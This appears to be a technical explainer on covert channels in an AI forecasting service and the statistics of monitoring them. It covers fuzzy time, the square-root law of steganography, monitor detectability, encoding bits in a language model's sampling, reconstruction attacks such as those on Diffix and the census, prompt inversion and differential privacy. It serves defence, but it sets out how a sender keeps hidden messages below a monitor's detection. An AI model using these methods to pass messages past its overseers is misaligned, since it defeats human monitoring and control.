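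The receiving program needed a clock to measure the speed. In 1991 Wei-Ming Hu of the Digital Equipment Corporation described fuzzy time, a set of techniques that add noise to every clock a program can read. His team built it into a secure system for the company's VAX computers. Programs on that system received clock ticks and other time signals only at random intervals averaging 20 milliseconds. The receiver could take about 50 readings per second instead of 1,000, and the sender no longer knew when each reading began. Hu's team reported that the leak fell below 10 bits per second and the system lost 5% to 6% of its processing capacity.

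Much of that reduction came from the slower clock rather than from the randomness, since going from 1,000 readings to 50 is already a 20-fold cut. Hu pointed out that a sender could try to compensate by using more distinct signals per reading, but the rate rises only logarithmically with the number of signals, while it falls in proportion to the number of readings. Likewise, issuing half as many forecasts halves the total amount they can carry.

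In 1993 Gray, in *On Introducing Noise into the Bus-Contention Channel*, questioned the figure of 10 bits per second. Hu's team had measured how fast a sender and receiver they had written could communicate. That rate is only a minimum for the channel's capacity, because a better-designed pair might communicate faster. Gray tried to calculate the capacity but could not, because even a tenth of a second allows 2¹⁰⁰ different sequences of signals. Trostle (1993), in *Modelling a Fuzzy Time System*, analysed a model of such a system with the same average interval of 20 milliseconds and found a predicted covert channel of roughly 50 bits per second. A company that tests its own forecasting service by trying to send messages through it would likewise find only a minimum. Shannon's formula gives a maximum, provided that the noise is Gaussian and independent and the shifts stay within the assumed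 size.

Gray also found that fuzzy time used up random numbers so quickly that the designers had settled for a lower-quality generator. If an attacker could predict the intervals, or even work them out afterwards, the protection would largely disappear. He proposed instead a scheme in which the connection to the memory switches at random between a secure mode and an ordinary one while the clocks stay accurate. The channel's capacity under this scheme can be calculated, and the operator can choose how much performance to give up to reduce it. Running in the secure mode all the time closes the channel completely.

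## What a monitor can detect

The totals so far assume that nobody checks the forecasts for a message. A sender that has to avoid suspicion must keep its forecasts looking honest, which can limit how much it sends far more than noise does. Steganography is the hiding of messages in innocent-looking objects such as photographs. *Capacity of Steganographic Channels* (Harmsen and Pearlman, 2008) treats the monitor's test as part of the channel. A message gets through only if the receiver reads it correctly and the test raises no alarm, so the capacity depends on both the test and the noise.

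Harmsen and Pearlman note that detection systems typically examine one image at a time and do not use the whole sequence. A monitor who checked forecasts one at a time would have little chance of noticing a 1-point shift. To find such shifts, the monitor has to combine evidence from many forecasts, as the receiver does.

### Measuring detectability

A monitor can raise a false alarm on honest forecasts or miss a message in altered ones. If it ignores the forecasts and raises alarms at random, the probabilities of these two errors add up to 1. The monitor's advantage over guessing is how far this sum falls below 1. With an advantage of 0.1, a monitor that raises false alarms on 5% of days with honest forecasts detects a message on at most 15% of the days that contain one.

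The best possible advantage depends on how much the honest and altered outputs differ in their probabilities. That is hard to calculate directly for a million forecasts, so researchers usually work with relative entropy:

D = Σ p ln(p/q),

where p is the probability of an output from the honest system, q is its probability from the altered one, and the sum runs over all possible outputs. D is zero if the two systems produce every output equally often. For independent forecasts, the total is the sum of the individual values. It also limits what any test can achieve, because the advantage is never more than √(D/2), a result known as Pinsker's inequality.

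In 1998 the cryptographer Christian Cachin used relative entropy, D, to define how secure a method of hiding messages is against detection. If D = 0, the method is perfectly secure, and no statistical test can do better than guessing, however much data is collected. If D is above zero, the method is less than perfectly secure, and a smaller D means better security.

### The square-root law

In *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis*, Ker studied a sender that divides a message among many objects and a monitor that pools the evidence from all of them. He found that the amount the sender can safely hide grows only as the square root of the number of objects, so a sender with four times as many forecasts would be able to safely hide only twice as much. He also found that in many situations the sender should leave some of the objects untouched.

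The slides for a later talk, *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (Ker, 2010), set out the law for a simple case in which the objects are n independent random bits and the hidden message changes how often a 1 appears. If the message grows faster than √n, a monitor with enough data can detect it almost without error, but if it grows more slowly, every test eventually becomes almost useless. Ker and his colleagues extended the proof to sequences in which each item depends on the one before, and saw the same pattern when they tested real detectors on images.

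The law is consistent with Shannon's work. At a fixed rate per forecast, the message grows in proportion to n, but the monitor's evidence also grows, eventually becoming overwhelming. A sender that wants to stay hidden therefore has to keep lowering its rate as n grows.

### The limit for Gaussian noise

Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, worked out the law for Gaussian noise, with a radio transmitter in mind. When their calculation is applied to forecasts, the monitor knows every honest prediction and the exact variance of the noise, but not the noise added to any particular forecast. As before, P is the mean squared shift and N is the noise variance.

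After subtracting the honest predictions, the monitor sees a bell curve with variance N if the service is honest, and N + P if the sender is active and its shifts also follow a bell curve. The relative entropy for one forecast is

D = ½[ln(1 + P/N) − P/(N + P)] ≈ ¼(P/N)².

The approximation holds when the shifts are much smaller than the noise. The square produces the law because a sender who halves P halves the information in each forecast but cuts the monitor's evidence to a quarter.

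Over n independent forecasts the relative entropy is n/4 × (P/N)². By Pinsker's inequality, the monitor's advantage A is then at most (P/N) × √(n/8). A sender that wants to keep the advantage below A can therefore use

P/N = A√(8/n).

Shannon's capacity formula gives about 0.72 × n × P/N bits for small shifts, so the total is

0.72 × n × A√(8/n) ≈ 2.04 × A√n bits.

With A = 0.1 and a million forecasts, this comes to 204 bits, or about a fifth of the 1,000-bit instruction in the running example. Sending the whole instruction would take about 24 million forecasts, or 24 days of output. Without a monitor, a sender making 1-point shifts under 5 points of noise could send it in less than an hour.

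| Forecasts | Bits with no monitor | Bits with the monitor's advantage held to 0.1 | Typical shift that stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 280 | 20 | 0.27 points |
| 1,000,000 | 28,000 | 204 | 0.08 points |
| 24,000,000 | 680,000 | 1,000 | 0.04 points |
| 365,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 3,900 | 0.02 points |

The table assumes 5 points of noise, and the second column assumes 1-point shifts. The typical hidden shift in a day's forecasts can be only 0.08 points. A sender limited to whole-point shifts could instead move about one forecast in 140.

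The law reduces capacity most in the largest systems. A full run of the ECMWF weather model could carry 10.7 billion hidden bits if nobody checked it. With this kind of monitor and independent noise on every value, the limit is about 125,000 bits, or 16 kilobytes.

Wang, Wornell and Zheng (2015) proved in *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* that a sender who keeps the total relative entropy over n forecasts below δ can send at most √(nδ) nats, whatever code they use. By Pinsker's inequality, an advantage of 0.1 corresponds to δ = 0.02, which again gives 204 bits for a million forecasts. The inequality is slightly loose, so at 204 bits the best test has an advantage of only about 0.08. The advantage reaches 0.1 at about 256 bits, and a defender who wants a safe ceiling should use that figure.

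### What the monitor has to do

Bash and colleagues showed that a monitor can enforce the square-root limit without knowing anything about the code. The monitor averages the squared differences between the forecasts and the honest predictions. If the average is clearly above N, something has been added.

If the sender moves every forecast up or down by 1 point under 5 points of noise, the average squared difference rises from 25 to 26. About 11,000 forecasts are enough to put that average three standard errors above its honest value. The service issues that many in 16 minutes, before a third of the instruction has got through. A sender that moves half the forecasts up by 1 point and leaves the others alone is easier to catch, because this raises the average forecast by half a point, which a monitor can detect from about 900 forecasts.

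The noise level does not appear in the final formula. If the defender doubles the standard deviation of the noise, the sender can double its shifts without becoming easier to detect, and a day's forecasts still carry 204 bits. The 1-point limit on shifts would start to reduce the total further only at about 60 points of noise. Extra noise therefore makes the forecasts less accurate without improving the defence against a careful sender.

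Added noise can even protect the sender. Bash, Goeckel and colleagues point out in their review article *Hiding Information in Noise* (2015) that hidden communication is impossible if the monitor's view has no noise. A defender who adds random noise to the forecasts should therefore keep a record of it, so that the monitor can subtract it and see any shifts the sender made directly.

Hidden messages are also easier to detect if the monitor keeps its data for longer. A sender that hid 204 bits every day would send nearly 4,900 bits in 24 days, but a monitor that tested all 24 days together would have an advantage of about 0.38 instead of 0.08. To stay within the original limit over the whole period, the sender could average only about 42 bits a day. The limit applies to all the forecasts the monitor eventually analyses together, and the sender may not know how many that will be.

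Wang and colleagues assume that the monitor sees exactly what the receiver sees, so hiding a message is impossible without a shared key. Ker reports that the square-root law holds only if the key grows at least in proportion to the message. In theory, a short password is therefore not enough for a 1,000-bit instruction, although in practice a cipher can stretch it into a long string of digits that looks random.

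### When the monitor does not know the honest predictions

A monitor often has only the published forecasts and a good idea of how they are usually distributed. The square-root law may then give no protection, because the sender, unlike the monitor, knows the honest predictions and can adjust to them.

*Covert Communication with Channel-State Information at the Transmitter* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2017) analyses a sender that knows part of the random variation in advance, while the receiver and the monitor know only its distribution. The sender can replace a little of that variation with the message, so the overall spread stays the same. The amount it can hide is then proportional to n, even though the monitor knows the exact distribution to expect when there is no message.

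In the running example, the sender knows the honest predictions, which have a standard deviation of about 29 points. If we treat their distribution as a bell curve, Lee and colleagues' formula gives 0.028 bits per forecast for 1-point shifts and 5 points of noise. This is almost the same as without a monitor, and the instruction again takes about 35,000 forecasts. As with Costa's theorem, the sender needs to know the whole block of honest predictions beforehand. If it learns them one at a time, Lee and colleagues' simpler method still gets about 840 bits a day past the monitor.

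Real forecasts lie between 0% and 100% and do not follow a bell curve, so these figures are approximate. But the difference between 204 and 28,000 bits a day shows how much more a monitor can detect with an independent source of honest predictions than with only a histogram of the published forecasts.

### When the monitor does not know the noise level

Even a monitor that has the honest predictions needs an accurate estimate of the noise. If the average squared difference from those predictions is 25.05 and the estimate was 25, the extra 0.05 could come from a message or from an error in the estimate. More forecasts do not settle which it is if the estimate is uncertain.

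*On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty* (He, Yan and colleagues, 2016) gives a formula for how much a sender can hide when the monitor doesn't know the exact noise variance. If the monitor knows the variance only to within 1% either way, and the sender keeps the monitor's average advantage to 0.1, the formula gives 0.0014 bits per forecast, however many forecasts the monitor collects. At about 1,400 bits per million forecasts, the whole instruction could be sent in about 17 hours instead of 24 days.

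An earlier method, which He and colleagues criticise, gives a higher estimate. It assumes the noise level least favourable to the monitor and, with the same 1% uncertainty, allows about 14,200 bits per million. A sender who relied on this estimate would often be caught, because the noise is rarely at that level.

A monitor can reduce the uncertainty by measuring the noise when it knows there is no message. Sobers, Bash and colleagues (2016) explain in *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* that the square-root law applies again if a radio monitor can use quiet periods to estimate the noise. The law no longer holds if the noise level keeps changing at random, because measurements from one period are then little help in estimating the noise in the next.

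The defender knows exactly how much noise it adds. The model's own variation between runs is harder to measure, because the monitor has to estimate it from forecasts known to be unaltered. Estimating the variance to within 1% would take about 20,000 of these forecasts, and the estimate could become outdated when the company updates the model or customers ask about different things. An AI service also may not have had a period without hidden messages. If the sender was active from the first day, the monitor would treat the altered forecasts as normal.

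### Messages hidden in random sampling

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a program usually draws one at random. Suppose a model asked the same question many times would answer 63% half the time and 64% the other half. A sender that controlled the draw could use each bit of an encrypted message to choose between the two answers. Encrypted bits look like fair coin tosses, so each answer would still appear half the time. Each forecast would carry 1 bit with D = 0, so the monitor could not detect the message even with unlimited data.

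The entropy of the sampling limits how many hidden bits each output can carry. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) describes perfectly secure methods that approach this limit as the blocks get longer. A 2002 method by Hopper, Langford and von Ahn sampled repeatedly until an output matched the message. Ker notes that this takes a lot of work and that the message has to be very small.

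More recently, Schroeder de Witt and others (2023) studied how close a sender can get to the limit with a given source. They used couplings, which are joint distributions of messages and outputs that leave the probabilities of each unchanged. According to *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024), a method is perfectly secure exactly when it comes from a coupling, and it conveys the most information when that coupling has the lowest possible entropy.

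*The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* argues that perfectly secure methods for hiding messages in complex data such as photographs are unlikely ever to exist, because nobody knows exactly how such data are distributed. This objection is much weaker for language models, which calculate the probabilities of their own outputs. But a separate program normally uses random numbers to choose each token from those probabilities. To hide messages in its choice of tokens, a model would have to influence that program or accurately imitate a random choice by itself.

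If the 4.1-point variation between runs of the GPT-5.4 forecasting system follows a bell curve and the service prints whole percents, each forecast has about 4 bits of entropy. About 250 forecasts could then carry the instruction without any statistical trace. Each forecast can carry far more this way than with 1-point shifts, because the sender can choose any answer the system might have given anyway.

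Adding noise to the forecasts afterwards reduces how much each one can carry but does not make the message detectable. With 5 points of noise, each forecast could still carry about 0.37 bits, so the instruction would need about 2,700 forecasts. Averaging many runs instead does not make the forecasts less accurate, but it reduces the capacity by less. The average of 100 runs, rounded to a whole percent, still has an entropy of about 1 bit, so about 1,000 forecasts could carry the instruction. Each forecast also takes 100 times as much computation.

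Many forecasting systems do not sample. A program that calculates the probability of a late parcel from its route and the weather gives the same answer every time, and so does a language model if the service reads the probabilities directly instead of drawing a token. The sampling entropy is then zero, so the sender can hide a message only by departing from the honest prediction. If a system needs randomness, a defender can get the same protection by supplying the random numbers, and can then also check an output by recomputing it.

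### Last-digit tests

Auditors and fraud investigators sometimes check the last digits of reported numbers. If the numbers vary widely and have enough digits, each final digit from 0 to 9 should appear about equally often. People who invent numbers tend to prefer some digits to others, so uneven last digits can be a sign of fabrication.

The test is sensitive when there are many forecasts. In a million forecasts, each final digit should appear about 100,000 times, with a standard deviation of 300, so a digit that appeared 101,000 times would stand out. A sender that wrote ordinary English into the last digits would probably be detected, because some letters are much more common than others.

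Encryption removes these patterns. Without the key, no practical test should be able to distinguish a good cipher's output from random digits, and cryptographers would consider the cipher broken if one could. An encrypted message therefore passes a last-digit test, as well as more elaborate tests that check pairs of digits or look for repeated sequences.

Final digits that look perfectly random may be suspicious when they come from a language model. The models that Dai and Wang tested mostly repeated a few values, so an even spread of final digits would be very unusual. To avoid suspicion, a sender would have to make its encrypted message follow the model's usual mix of values, so the numbers could carry much less hidden information.

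## Rebuilding hidden data from many noisy answers

A monitor that checks whether forecasts have been altered misses secrets that unaltered numbers reveal. In the earlier payroll example, two exact averages were enough to work out one salary. Most published figures are less exact because of rounding, sampling or deliberate noise. A reconstruction attack combines many of these inexact figures to rebuild the data behind them.

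### Dinur and Nissim's two theorems

*Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy* (Dinur and Nissim, 2003) models a private database as a string of n secret bits, one per person. Each bit might record whether that person has missed a loan payment. An attacker can pick any group of people and ask how many of them have a 1. The database returns a number within E of the true count.

The first theorem concerns an attacker with unlimited time, who asks about all 2ⁿ possible groups and then looks for any string that fits every answer to within E. The true string fits, so the search always succeeds, and any string it finds is wrong in at most 4E places. The proof starts with the people whose true bit is 1 but who have a 0 in the attacker's string. They are one of the groups the attacker asked about. The group's true count is its size, and its count in the attacker's string is 0. Both are within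 E of the same answer, so the group has at most 2E members. By the same argument, at most 2E people have a true bit of 0 but a 1 in the attacker's string.

With 1,000 secret bits and errors of up to 10, the attacker would get at most 40 bits wrong. But this would take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ questions, which nobody can ask, so the second theorem matters more in practice. It needs only about n log² n questions about random groups, and a computer can process the answers in a reasonable time. Bach (2020), in *Differential privacy and noisy confidentiality concepts for European population statistics*, restates the result that the attacker can recover all but a small fraction of the string if the errors stay below the order of √n. For 1,000 bits, √n is about 32 and n log² n is about 100,000. The service in the running example would give that many answers in less than two and a half hours. These figures are only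 a rough guide, because the theorem describes what happens as n grows.

The square root arises because mistakes partly cancel. Suppose a candidate string has 100 wrong bits. A random group includes about half of them, and zeros that should be ones partly offset ones that should be zeros, but the candidate's count will still typically differ from the true count by 5 or more. If the database's errors never exceed 1, each question rules out at least 62% of such candidates on average, and fewer than 800 questions are enough to eliminate all of them.

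Errors somewhat larger than √n can hide all the secret bits. If the bits are like coin tosses, the database could answer every question with half the size of the group. Those answers would reveal nothing about anyone, but they would also be useless. For groups of about 500 people, they would typically be off by about 11 and hardly ever by more than 55.

### Four secret bits by hand

Suppose four customers, A, B, C and D, have the secret bits 1, 0, 1 and 1. The attacker knows only that each answer may be off by 1.

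| Group | True count | Answer given | What it implies | Strings still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 16 |
| A, B, C, D | 3 | 4 | At least three ones | 5 |
| A, B | 1 | 0 | At most one 1 | 2 |
| B, C | 1 | 0 | At most one 1 | 1 |

The first answer shows that at most one customer has a 0. The second shows that A and B cannot both have a 1, so one of them has the only 0. The third shows the same for B and C, so B must have the 0. Together, the three answers reveal all four bits, even though each one was wrong.

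The attacker was lucky with these errors. If the database had given the exact counts of 3, 1 and 1, the attacker would still have had to allow for an error of 1 in each, leaving 11 of the 16 strings possible. When the errors are random, the attacker can make up for bad luck by asking more questions.

### Solving for a longer secret

An attacker can't check every possible string of 1,000 bits. The efficient attack avoids this by letting each unknown bit take any value between 0 and 1, such as 0.8. Finding values that fit the answers is then a linear program, a kind of problem that standard software can solve quickly. The attacker then rounds each value to 0 or 1.

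Kasiviswanathan, Rudelson and Smith (2012), in *The Power of Linear Reconstruction Attacks*, compare two ways of choosing the values. Least squares minimises the sum of the squared errors and is faster. Linear-programming decoding minimises the sum of the absolute errors. It still works when a limited share of the answers is wildly wrong, so giving an occasional absurd answer doesn't protect a database.

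In the running example, suppose the service holds a private yes-or-no fact about each of 1,000 customers. It honestly reports the percentage of "yes" in random groups of about 500, with fresh noise each time. Let the noise have a standard deviation of s people. In a group of 500, 5 percentage points of noise is 25 people. If the attacker collects m answers, least squares estimates each customer's bit (1 for yes, 0 for no) with a standard deviation of about 2s/√m. Rounding gives the wrong bit only if the estimate is off by more than 0.5.

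| Standard deviation of the noise | Bits wrong after 100,000 answers | Bits wrong after 1,000,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1 | 0 |
| 10 points | 58 | 0 |
| 27 points | 280 | 32 |
| 60 points | 397 | 202 |

Guessing would get 500 wrong. Noise of 27 points limited a day's coded message to 1,000 bits, but here it leaves 97% of the private facts exposed. This is partly because the honest percentages vary by about 1.6 points from group to group, which stands out from the noise more than a hidden shift of 1 point does.

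An error of 27 points is 135 people, far more than the 55 that was enough for the database that always answered "half". That database's errors depended on the secret and exactly cancelled the information in each answer. Independent noise doesn't depend on the secret, so it averages out over many answers.

### The attack on Diffix

*Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (Cohen and Nissim, 2019) tests the attack on Diffix, a commercial product made by Aircloak. Diffix let analysts ask unlimited counting questions about private data and added Gaussian noise to the answers. To stop attackers from repeating a question and averaging the answers, its designers made the noise depend on the question's wording and the records it covered. Diffix also withheld small counts and restricted the forms a question could take. From December 2017 to May 2018, Aircloak offered up to $5,000 for successful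 attacks.

The hardest part was asking about random groups of customers. Diffix added more noise for every condition in a question, so listing many customers would have produced a very noisy answer. Cohen and Nissim instead selected a practically random group with a single short condition that used arithmetic on the customer numbers.

They tried to recover the status of loans in real data from a Czech bank. They asked 3,500 questions about a range of customer numbers that contained 73 loans, and the answers had noise with a standard deviation of 4. The linear program recovered all 73 secret bits. It also recovered every bit in three other ranges, with 110, 130 and 142 loans.

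In simulations with 100 records and 2,550 questions, average accuracy fell below 99% when the noise reached 5 and below 95% when it reached 7. With noise of 4, accuracy passed 95% at 1,150 questions and 99% at 2,050. A laptop solved each linear program in under 4 seconds.

The attacker had to know the customer numbers in advance, although a simulated version of the attack found 11 of the 12 numbers in use in a range of 100, with no false positives. Aircloak said it had fixed the weakness, but Cohen and Nissim had not examined the fix when they wrote. Bach points out that the original proofs assume a strict limit on the size of the errors, which Gaussian noise does not have. The attack on Diffix shows that this gap gives little protection in practice.

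### The 2010 US census

Statistical agencies long protected tables less strictly than individual records because they assumed that totals reveal less. For the 2010 census, the US Census Bureau swapped some households' records between places and then published more than 150 billion statistics. Many described a single census block, which can have just one resident. In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) used 34 of the 180 sets of tables to rebuild a record of every resident's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity.

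One block in Jefferson County, Alabama, had 16 residents. Some census tables gave the number of men and women in each age group, and others gave the same counts for each race. Only one set of 16 records fits all the tables. That set includes just one man in his late sixties, so anyone who knew a man of that age on the block could learn the race and ethnicity in his census record.

For 70% of inhabited blocks, with 97 million residents, only one set of records fits the published tables when age is given in 38 bands, so an attacker can be certain of the result without seeing any confidential data. Across the country, at most 20.1% of the rebuilt records could differ from the Census Bureau's swapped file. In *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, Muralidhar (2022) had objected that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the published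 tables. That cannot be true of blocks with only one solution, but the objection still has some force for the others.

To put names to the rebuilt records, an attacker needs a list of people with their address, sex and age. Abowd and colleagues tried the attack with commercial lists from around 2010 and with a near-perfect list taken from the census. They counted a match as confirmed if the race and ethnicity in the rebuilt record agreed with the person's confidential census response. They compared the attack with guessing that everyone has the most common race and ethnicity on their block.

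| List of names | Method | Attempted matches | Confirmed matches | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | Rebuilt records | 166.1 million | 68.5 million | 41.2% |
| Commercial | Guessing | 166.1 million | 76.3 million | 45.9% |
| From the census | Rebuilt records | 267.8 million | 208.5 million | 77.9% |
| From the census | Guessing | 267.8 million | 205.1 million | 76.6% |

With the commercial lists, guessing did better than the attack. Critics had already made this point about earlier results, in which the Bureau reported about 180 million confirmed matches. John Abowd, then the Bureau's chief scientist, called those results "conclusive, indisputable, and alarming", according to *Shots taken shots returned regarding the census motivation for using differential privacy* (2021). The demographers Ruggles and Van Riper replied with a simulation in which random guesses did about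 as well. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* reports a similar result with real census data and argues that such guesses are ordinary statistical inference, which is the purpose of a census.

Abowd and colleagues accept that overall match rates are a poor measure of privacy, and instead examine what an attacker can learn about someone only because that person's answers went into the tables. Suppose nine people on a block are White and one is Asian. Guessing "White" for everyone is right for 90% of them and exposes nobody, but it is wrong about the Asian resident, whose race the rebuilt records can identify correctly. In the exactly rebuilt blocks, the attack inferred race and ethnicity with 95% accuracy for 3.4 million people whose race or ethnicity differed from the majority on their block and who were the only resident of their sex and age group.

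This is a convincing reply, but 3.4 million is about 1% of the population, so the headline figure of 180 million greatly overstated what the tables had revealed. The true exposure was probably larger than 1%, because the attack did not use most of the tables, including all those about households.

### The ban on noise in 2026

The Bureau responded by adopting differential privacy, which adds carefully measured noise, for the 2020 census. Abowd and colleagues found that this method stopped their attack, and that the alternatives either failed to stop it or made the figures too inaccurate for drawing voting districts.

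The U.S. Department of Commerce, the Bureau's parent department, has since reversed that policy. Its order *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), which took effect on 4 June, bans added noise in all new statistics from the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The order makes coarsening (rounding or grouping figures) the preferred method and allows the agencies to withhold figures only as a last resort. It gives no reason, but according to the North Carolina Office of State Budget and Management (2026), officials have said that noise erodes trust because the methods are hard to explain.

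The U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) says the ban also covers record swapping and synthetic data. The published 2020 census figures will stay as they are. The Bureau plans to release trial data for the 2030 census in mid-2027, and its main annual household survey has until 2029 to change. *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026), from the data users' association APDU, predicts less privacy, less usable data or both. Damien Desfontaines, a privacy researcher, argues in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that exact figures make an attack much easier, because the attacker can solve the equations without allowing for errors.

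Dinur and Nissim's theorem covers any kind of error below the limit, including error from rounding alone. Rounding counts to the nearest 10 creates errors of at most 5, well under the limit of 32 for 1,000 records. Publishing fewer tables helps more, because it leaves the attacker with fewer equations. When Abowd and colleagues left out two of their 34 tables, the number of people in blocks with a unique solution fell from 97.2 million to 82.9 million.

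### Recovering a language model's prompt

AI systems also publish figures that depend on private data but need not be counts. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues showed that an attacker can turn the error rates of classifiers, or the coefficients of regression models, into equations of the same kind. Because a secret bit is either 0 or 1, any term that depends on it takes one of two known values, so the attacker can write the term as a linear function of the bit. In a regression, the influences of all the records on each coefficient also add up to zero at the best fit. Each published model therefore gives the attacker new equations about the private records.

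A language model's output can reveal its prompt, the text it is responding to. In 2023 John Morris and colleagues trained a second model to reconstruct the prompt from the probabilities a language model gives each possible next token. They called this language model inversion. On Llama 2 7B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, their method recovered 27% of hidden prompts exactly. Showing users only some of the probabilities did not prevent the attack, because an attacker could recover the others through repeated queries.

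In 2025 Murtaza Nazir and colleagues improved on this by using the probabilities from several successive tokens of the answer. Their method exactly recovered 2 to 3.5 times as many prompts as earlier methods, and on one test set the rate rose from 17% to 60%. An inverter trained on 16 tokens recovered even more when it received 32. As with the census tables, having more outputs that depended on the same secret made it easier to recover.

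Domingo-Ferrer (2025), in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, argues that most attacks on AI models are less effective in the real world than the literature suggests. He notes that trying every possibility is already infeasible for a 64-bit secret. His argument concerns training data, whereas inversion recovers the text the model is currently processing. Inversion also does not try every possibility, because the second model has learned what prompts usually look like.

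A single forecast reveals much less than a full list of probabilities. A forecast in whole percents holds at most 6.66 bits, so revealing a 1,000-bit prompt would take at least 151 forecasts. But if the service puts the same confidential instructions before every question, a million forecasts a day may depend on them. Neither study tried to recover prompts from forecasts, so we don't know how many forecasts that would take in practice.

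### The same decoding problem without a chosen code

Someone reading a deliberately hidden message has much the same task as Cohen and Nissim had, which is to find the string of bits that best fits a long list of noisy numbers.

A sender can do better than these attackers because it chooses the code. An attacker can use only the equations that the data and the permitted questions provide, and many published tables repeat information from other tables. In the example with 1,000 customers and 5 points of noise, an attacker using least squares needs about 97,000 answers to get all but one bit right. A sender whose shifts matched the natural variation of 1.6 points could convey 1,000 bits in about 15,000 forecasts with a near-perfect code.

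Unlike a hidden message, a reconstruction attack needs no agreed code, only the published answers and a description of what they measure. A company can protect its customers' private facts by keeping them out of the model's inputs, because it knows which facts those are. It cannot block a hidden message this way, because the message could contain anything the sender knows.

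## What differential privacy guarantees against a hidden message

Reconstruction attacks showed that noise chosen by rule of thumb can fail once an attacker has enough answers. In 2006 Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced differential privacy, which lets a defender choose a guarantee first and then calculate how much noise it requires. They designed it to protect people in a database, but a defender can also use it to limit a hidden message.

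### The definition

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that a database should reveal nothing about a person that one couldn't learn without it. Dwork later showed that no useful database can meet that standard, as Alvim, Andrés and colleagues (2011) recount in *Differential Privacy*. If a survey finds that smoking causes cancer, anyone who knows that a man smokes learns something about his health, even if he never took part. Differential privacy limits only how much the results depend on any one person's data.

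Let M be the procedure that produces the outputs, and let x and x′ be two inputs that differ in one protected item. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S].

If epsilon is 0, the outputs don't depend on the protected item. With an epsilon of 0.1, changing the item makes any output at most 10.5% more likely. With an epsilon of 1, it makes any output at most 2.7 times as likely. Someone who starts out thinking two possibilities are equally likely can be at most 52.5% sure of one after seeing the output if epsilon is 0.1, 73% sure if it is 1, and 99.995% sure if it is 10.

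### Randomised response and Laplace noise

The simplest example is randomised response, which dates from 1965, before differential privacy was defined. It lets people answer an embarrassing yes-or-no question without giving themselves away. Each person tosses a coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. On average, three answers in four are true, and nobody can tell which. Someone whose true answer is "yes" is three times as likely to say "yes" as someone whose true answer is "no", so epsilon is ln 3, or about 1.1. The surveyor can still estimate the share of people whose true answer is "yes". If 40% of the answers are "yes", the true share is about 30%.

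For any other epsilon, the procedure reports the true bit with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and the opposite bit otherwise.

The Laplace mechanism does the same for numbers. It adds noise with probability density proportional to e^(−|z|/b), where z is the amount of noise and b sets its scale. Shifting this curve by a distance Δ changes its height at any point by at most a factor of e^(Δ/b). Setting b = Δ/ε therefore gives the chosen epsilon, where Δ is the sensitivity, the most that changing the protected item can alter the number. One person can change a count by 1, so a count with epsilon 0.1 needs b = 10. The standard deviation of the noise is 1.41 times b.

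Gaussian noise doesn't quite meet the definition, because the ratio of probabilities has no upper limit far out in the tails. *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (Bun and Steinke, 2016) uses a relaxed definition that covers Gaussian noise.

### Making the message the protected input

In differential privacy, the protected item is usually one person's record. To limit a hidden message, the defender has to treat the whole message as the protected item. Every published forecast must then be almost as likely if the sender chose message m as if the sender chose another message, m′.

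As before, the defender has to add the noise after the model has finished and keep its source out of the model's reach. Even if nobody tampers with the software, it can generate the noise incorrectly. In 2012 Ilya Mironov showed that standard ways of generating Laplace noise on a computer can reveal the original number through the last few digits of the result. His remedy includes rounding the noisy forecast.

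In the running example, suppose the sender can move each forecast up or down by 1 percentage point. Changing the message can then change a forecast from 62% to 64%, so the sensitivity is 2 points. An epsilon of 0.1 therefore requires Laplace noise with b = 20 points.

This guarantee doesn't depend on how the code works or what the receiver knows, so it holds even if the receiver has every honest prediction. Bun and Steinke prove that no later processing of the outputs can weaken it, which covers any decoding method.

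### From epsilon to bits

To convert epsilon to bits, we start with the privacy loss of an output, which is the logarithm of how much more likely the output is under m than under m′. By the definition of differential privacy, this loss lies between −ε and ε. Its average is much smaller than ε because positive and negative losses largely cancel.

In randomised response with epsilon 0.1, the report matches the true bit 52.5% of the time, for a loss of +0.1, and differs from it 47.5% of the time, for a loss of −0.1. The average loss is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, which is ε²/2. *Differential Privacy as a Mutual Information Constraint* (Cuff and Yu, 2016) gives the largest average loss that any ε-differentially private output can have. For small epsilon, this maximum is very close to ε²/2 nats, and an output with only two values can reach it.

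This average loss is the relative entropy between the outputs under the two messages. The mutual information between message and output compares the outputs under each message with the average over all messages. Mixing messages together can only bring them closer on average, so the mutual information is at most the average over pairs of messages. Each output therefore reveals at most

ε²/2 nats = 0.72 × ε² bits.

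Bun and Steinke prove this bound and show that the bounds for separate outputs add up, so n forecasts reveal at most 0.72 × n × ε² bits. The limit holds even if the sender adapts later forecasts to earlier published ones, as long as each forecast gets fresh noise.

The limit that McGregor and colleagues found in 2010 is proportional to epsilon, whereas the newer bound is proportional to its square. *Lower bounds in differential privacy* (De, 2011) gives the older limit as 3εn nats for a database with n entries. If the message counts as a single entry, that is 0.43 bits per output at epsilon 0.1, compared with 0.0072 bits under the newer bound. A defender relying on the older bound would need about 160 times as much noise to keep a day's forecasts to 1,000 bits.

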